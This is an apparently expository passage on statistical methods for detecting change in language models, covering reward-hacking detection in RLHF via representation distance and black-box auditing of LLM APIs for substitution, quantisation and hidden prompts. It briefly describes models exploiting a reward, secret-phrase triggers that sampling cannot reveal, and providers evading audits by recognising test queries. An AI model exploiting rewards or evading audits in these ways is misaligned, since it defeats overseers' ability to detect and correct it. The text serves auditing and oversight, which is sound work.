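A KL penalty also discourages harmless changes in wording. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, argue that this restricts training too much, and penalise drift in the reward model's internal representation instead. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a short list of numbers. Training rewards it for keeping information about which response people preferred and penalises it for keeping any other information about the text.

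Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that exploited the reward were outliers in this representation. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a response lies from those of the model before reinforcement learning, accounting for the spread and correlation of the numbers in the representation. The new penalty grows with this distance, so a model can rephrase an answer freely as long as the answer's representation stays close to those of the earlier model's responses.

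The reward depends only on the representation, so a model gains nothing by exploiting details that the compression removes. But the true value of an answer may depend on those details. If the representation drops the difference between a correct figure and an invented one, neither the reward nor the penalty will change when the model starts inventing figures.

Miao and colleagues also use the distance as a warning sign. They flag a response if a distance that large would occur less than 1% of the time under a multivariate bell curve, and track the share of flagged responses during training. With 1,000 responses, the test should flag about 10 by chance, with a standard deviation of 3, so a rise to 20 would be noticeable. The representation may not follow a bell curve, so a trainer should first check how many of the original model's responses the test flags.

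## Auditing whether a deployed model has changed

A developer can measure a model's drift by reading its probabilities. Customers, researchers and regulators who reach a model through a provider's interface usually see only its responses. The provider may fine-tune the model, swap it for a cheaper one or break something by accident. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, report that infrastructure bugs degraded the responses of Anthropic's Claude in 2025 and went undetected for weeks. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to one version, so 18 random responses would have had a 95% chance of including an affected one. But an auditor would also have had to recognise that the original model was unlikely to write that response.

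An auditor compares the served model with a reference, such as a local copy of published weights or responses saved when a regulator approved the model. The auditor may conclude that the two differ, or that any difference is smaller than some limit ε, but no number of samples can show that they are exactly equal. As with manipulation tests, finding no difference shows that any difference is smaller than ε only if the test would probably have detected a difference of ε.

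### Telling two known distributions apart

Suppose first that the auditor knows both the reference distribution P and the distribution Q that the provider may have substituted. The number of samples then depends on the squared Hellinger distance,

H² = 1 − Σ √(P(x) · Q(x)), summed over all x.

The sum of √(P(x)Q(x)) over all outcomes x is 1 when P and Q are identical and 0 when they have no outcome in common. For n independent samples, this sum is raised to the nth power, so every extra sample shrinks it by the same factor. Total variation follows no such rule, which is why *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) uses Hellinger distance, H, which can be calculated from the sum. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024) state in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* that keeping the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss both below δ takes about ln(1/δ)/H²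 samples, up to a constant factor.

Since H² lies between TV²/2 and TV, the number of responses needed lies between about 1/TV and 1/TV². The table shows how many responses are needed to keep each error rate at or below 5% for two changes with the same total variation.

| Change in refusal rate | TV | H² | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0% to 1% | 0.01 | 0.005 | 300 |
| From 50% to 51% | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 27,000 |

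If the old model never refuses, a single refusal proves that the model has changed, so false alarms are impossible. The auditor needs the 300 responses only to limit the chance of missing a change. Lowering that chance to one in a million would take about 1,400 responses. Pensia and colleagues use a similar example to show that limiting one kind of error can take more samples than limiting the other.

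### Detecting a change of unknown form

Usually the auditor doesn't know how the provider might have changed the model and wants to detect any change of at least ε. The table gives the number of samples needed for k possible outcomes, leaving out constant factors.

| Task | Samples | For k = 1 million and ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Test equality with a known distribution (identity testing) | √k/ε² | 100,000 |
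| Test equality when the reference is also only sampled (equivalence testing) | k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), or √k/ε² if larger | 215,000 from each |
| Certify closeness while accepting differences up to about ε/2 (tolerant testing) | k/(ε² ln k) | 7.2 million |

An identity test can succeed with far fewer samples than there are outcomes because it can count repeats. Suppose the reference model picks uniformly among a million answers, and the served model picks uniformly among only half of them. The total variation distance between the two is 0.5. Among 10,000 responses, the auditor should find about 50 matching pairs if nothing has changed and about 100 if the model has changed. The standard deviation of the lower count is about 7, so the change is easy to detect, even though the auditor has seen at most 1% of the possible answers.

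This method can mistake a small, harmless difference in the served model for a large one. If the provider's software moves just 1% of the probability onto a single answer, that answer produces about 5,000 matching pairs. The total variation is only 0.01, yet the count rises far more than it did for the change of 0.5. An auditor could spot and discount one answer, but small shifts spread over many answers are harder to separate from large ones. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) shows how the number of samples needed rises with the difference the auditor accepts. In the example with a million outcomes, a test with about 100,000 samples can accept differences up to about 0.001 without needing more samples. Accepting differences comparable to ε raises the number to the millions, the same order that Jiao and colleagues found for estimating the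 total variation itself.

An auditor can certify that two models are close on a specific behaviour, although, as explained earlier, they cannot certify from any sample that the models are close on all the long responses they might write. For example, suppose the reference model refuses 10% of requests and the deployed model's refusal rate is the same. With about 4,900 responses from each model, the auditor has a 90% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points.

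### A change in one response per thousand

If a provider alters one response in a thousand, the total variation is at most 0.001. About 3,000 queries give an auditor a 95% chance of seeing at least one altered response. If the auditor sees none among 3,000, the rate of altered responses is below one in a thousand with 95% confidence.

Both statements assume that the auditor can recognise an altered response and that the old model never gave one. If the old model already gave such responses 1% of the time, a rise to 1.1% is also a change of 0.001, but detecting it takes about 112,000 responses when the auditor knows the old rate exactly. When the auditor has to estimate both rates, it takes about 225,000 responses from each model.

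A change that is rare across all requests may be common on one topic. If the provider has altered every answer about one medicine, and one request in a thousand is about that medicine, an auditor who suspects this needs only a few queries about it. If the change depends on a secret phrase, the two models behave identically on every prompt without the phrase, so no number of such prompts will reveal the change.

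A provider can also route only some requests to a cheaper model. Suppose the cheaper model writes a share s of the responses. If the two models mostly give the same kinds of response at different rates, the number of samples needed to detect the substitution is roughly proportional to 1/s², so detecting a 10% substitution takes about 100 times as many queries as detecting a full one.

### Tests that look for only some differences

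Practical tests need only tens or hundreds of queries because they ignore most of the ways two models can differ. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares completions of the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. If completions agree more within each model's sample than between the two samples, the models probably differ. This is called a kernel test, and the resulting distance is called the maximum mean discrepancy.

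With this way of counting, the test depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose one model writes "approve: safe" or "reject: unsafe" and another writes "approve: unsafe" or "reject: safe", with each model choosing between its two outputs equally often. Their total variation is 1, but the test can't tell them apart because each token is equally common at its position in both models' outputs. Gao and colleagues accept this limitation because a kernel sensitive to every difference had much less power, which is the probability of detecting a real change.

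The experiment used 25 prompts, each a fragment of a Wikipedia article, and 50-token completions. With an average of ten completions per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the median power was 77.4% across watermarking and several kinds of quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save money. The test had low power against the mildest kind, which halves the precision from 32 to 16 bits.

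Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, spread their queries over more prompts. They send each of 100 prompts to the served model once, and sample 100 responses per prompt from a local copy of the reference model. They then score every response by how low its tokens rank when the local copy orders possible tokens by likelihood. If the two models are the same, the served response's score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local scores for that prompt. A shift in these positions across the 100 prompts indicates that the served model differs from the reference.

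The table shows power averaged over every share of requests that the provider might route to the changed model, from none to all. A test that cannot detect the change should score about 0.05, its false-alarm rate.

| Change | Rank test | Kernel test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| The same three models, 8-bit | 0.05 to 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
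| Hidden prompt that removes safeguards | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

Both tests therefore detect hidden prompts far better than they detect 8-bit quantisation. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also found quantisation hard to detect with a range of methods. For smaller quantised models, the kernel test's power stayed below 20%, and for larger ones it fell to about the false-alarm rate when only 20% of responses came from the quantised version. Trained text classifiers were right about half the time, no better than chance. Gemma-2-9B scored 71.9% on a standard knowledge test both before and after quantisation. So an auditor should measure a test's power on the suspected change instead of relying on a published median.

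### Reading probabilities and choosing sensitive prompts

Some providers return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, so a test needs far fewer responses. Estimating a token probability of 30% to within one percentage point (one standard error) takes about 2,100 sampled responses, while a single log-probability gives it directly, apart from small fluctuations caused by hardware and other users' requests. The test in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) sends the single letter "x", requests one token, and compares the average log-probabilities in two batches of ten responses.

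They tested this on 290 altered versions of five small models. A changed model scored higher than an unchanged one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for the kernel test. Hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year instead of $146. However, only 23% of the endpoints that they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. (An endpoint is one model served by one provider.)

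When only text is available, choosing the right prompt can also reduce the number of responses needed to detect a change. Suppose two tokens are exactly tied as the most likely first token of a response, and a change to the model raises the internal score (logit) of one of them by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises only from 50% to 50.25%, and detecting this takes about 430,000 responses. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so a few responses are enough. On an ordinary prompt at low temperature, one token is already far ahead, so the same change has no visible effect.

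The 2026 paper by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues builds a test on such ties. The auditor finds them by sending many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that give more than one answer. Rounding and hardware noise make ties common enough that 78% of 131 commercial endpoints had at least one. Each check takes 15 queries, three on each of five prompts. The test was about as accurate as log-probability tracking and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks, while the best kernel test needed $67 to approach that accuracy.

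### Findings on commercial services

Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from the published weights. Each audit cost less than $1. The researchers counted an endpoint as different only if it failed the test against both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of the weights, because an honest provider might use either. One provider's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

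These differences are too consistent to be due to chance, since an endpoint had to fail at least half of ten repeated tests to count as different, and each test had a 1% false-alarm rate. But they don't prove that a provider substituted another model. Zhu and colleagues found that the kernel test flagged one endpoint every time because its software left out the space at the start of each response. Once they restored the space, the test flagged the endpoint 21% of the time. Even running an unmodified model on a different type of graphics processor raised the kernel test's false-alarm rate to between 8% and 14%, above the intended 5%.

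Monitoring over time has also found changes. Log-probability tracking flagged 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints in more than four months, 34 of them in models with openly published weights. At least one of the 37 was probably a change in how the provider's software displayed tokens. The researchers had contacted four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two declined to give details and two didn't reply. The test based on ties flagged 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. For one of these, a public changelog confirmed that the provider had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger model.

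Newer tests are designed to allow for legitimate variation. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats the many honest ways of serving a model as one combined null hypothesis. Its audit met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints and detected a 10% substitution with a few hundred requests. If those endpoints were a random sample, 26 successes would still be compatible with failure on up to 11% of honest endpoints. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) sorts outputs into coarse categories before estimating KL, then subtracts the bias the estimate would have for an unchanged model. It reports drift between runs separately, because a model can be stable within one run and still differ from the previous one.

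### Tests that may stop at any time

An auditor who runs a new test at the 5% level every day for 30 days has a 79% chance of flagging an unchanged model at least once. Log-probability tracking made about 375,000 hourly comparisons, so a 1% false-alarm rate would have produced thousands of false alarms. The researchers instead required a jump of at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average, which makes false alarms rare but also misses smaller changes.

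A sequential test lets the auditor check for a change after each response without raising the false-alarm rate. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a method based on betting. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the new model's responses differ from the old one's. The odds are set so that the stake can't grow on average if nothing has changed. In that case, the probability that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so an auditor who wants a 5% false-alarm rate declares a change when the stake reaches 20.

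For example, the auditor gives both models the same prompt and has a classifier label each response as toxic or not. The stake grows by 40% if only the new model's response is toxic, shrinks by 40% if only the old model's is, and otherwise stays the same. If the model hasn't changed, gains and losses are equally likely. Nine gains without a loss raise the stake to 20.7 and end the test.

The best possible bet multiplies the stake by the probability of each response under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. The logarithm of the stake then grows on average by the KL divergence of the new model from the old, so the expected number of responses is about

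ln(1/α) / KL.

If the refusal rate rises from 10% to 20%, the KL divergence is 0.044 nats per response, and the test needs about 67 responses. A rise from 10% to 12% needs about 1,400. The formula underestimates the number of responses needed for rare behaviour. If a behaviour's rate rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the formula gives about 500 responses, but the auditor can't declare a change until the behaviour first appears, which takes 1,000 responses on average.

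In practice, the auditor doesn't know the new distribution. Richter and colleagues train a small network on the earlier responses to choose each bet, so the average growth the network achieves replaces the KL in the formula. They also allow for harmless differences by dividing the stake by e^ε after every prompt. The stake then can't grow on average unless the network could find a difference of more than ε between the two models' scores. Their limit on the size of the bets means that such a difference also implies a total variation of more than ε.

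Researchers fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each during training. With up to 2,000 responses, the test detected even the Llama-3 versions closest to the original nearly 80% of the time, and false alarms stayed below 5%. When comparing the translation quality of two quite different models, it nearly always found the difference within 100 samples. Results near the chosen tolerance, ε, were less clear. For one model, 3 of 24 tests raised a false alarm at two settings of ε, though three or more would occur about 12% of the time even if the true rate were 5%.

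A long-running test can also become slow to react. If the auditor keeps betting on a rise in refusals from 10% to 20%, and the rise comes only after 1,000 unchanged responses, the stake will have shrunk so far that the test needs about 890 more responses to detect it instead of 67. Starting a new test every week, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.05/52, reduces this to about 160 and keeps the false-alarm rate for the whole year below 5%. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) applies the same kind of sequential evidence to numerical representations of responses, so the auditor doesn't have to choose one behaviour in advance.

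### Which prompts, and who recognises them

An audit's conclusion applies only to the kind of prompts the auditor used. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, one provider's Llama-3.1 8B passed on Wikipedia passages but failed on coding tasks and general instructions. Spreading queries over more prompts helps here too. The test based on ties worked better with ten responses to each of five prompts than with fifty responses to one prompt.

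The most sensitive prompts are often the easiest for a provider to recognise. A provider could answer every request consisting of the letter "x" with the original model, or with a stored response, and use a cheaper model for all other requests. Cai and colleagues describe the same evasion for public benchmarks. If the provider recognises 90% of audit queries, a full substitution looks to the auditor like a 10% one, and if it recognises them all, the audit provides no information about which model ordinary users get.

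Zhu and colleagues therefore draw their prompts from real conversations and send each only once. They did not test this against a provider who knows the method and reroutes prompts likely to give unusual scores. An auditor can make test prompts harder to recognize by sending recent user requests from ordinary accounts at random times, but can't measure how often the provider still recognizes them.

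A provider who cooperates can offer stronger evidence. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts tests of whole distributions with checks in which the auditor and the provider share a random seed. The auditor's reference model then makes the same random choices as the provider's model, which leaves much less variation to average out. Cai and colleagues recommend secure hardware that attests which code and weights it ran. In their test, it reduced total throughput by less than 3% under heavy load. The auditor still has to trust the hardware manufacturer.

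### A reporting template

An audit report should show which changes the test could have missed. The right-hand column gives an invented example for a model that answers medical questions.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim under test | The refusal rate is the same as at approval, and the model doesn't reveal personal data. |
| Reference | 3,000 responses saved at approval, with the model version, system prompt and temperature |
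| Prompts | 3,000 new prompts drawn at random from last month's user requests, each sent once |
| Accepted differences | Changes in hardware or numerical precision that leave the refusal rate within two points |
| Test, fixed in advance | Difference in refusal rates, 5% false-alarm rate, one look at the data |
| Power | 90% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 10% to 12.7% |
| Result | Refusals rose from 10.0% to 11.0%, with a 95% interval for the change from −0.6 to +2.6 points |
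| Rare behaviour | No personal data in 3,000 responses, so the rate is below one in a thousand with 95% confidence |
| Conclusion | No change detected, but a rise of more than two points remains possible |
| Outside the audit | Other behaviours, secret triggers, and any special treatment of recognised audit queries |

If the auditor ran earlier tests or tried other statistics, the report should list them too. For a sequential test, the report should give the stopping rule, start date and final stake.
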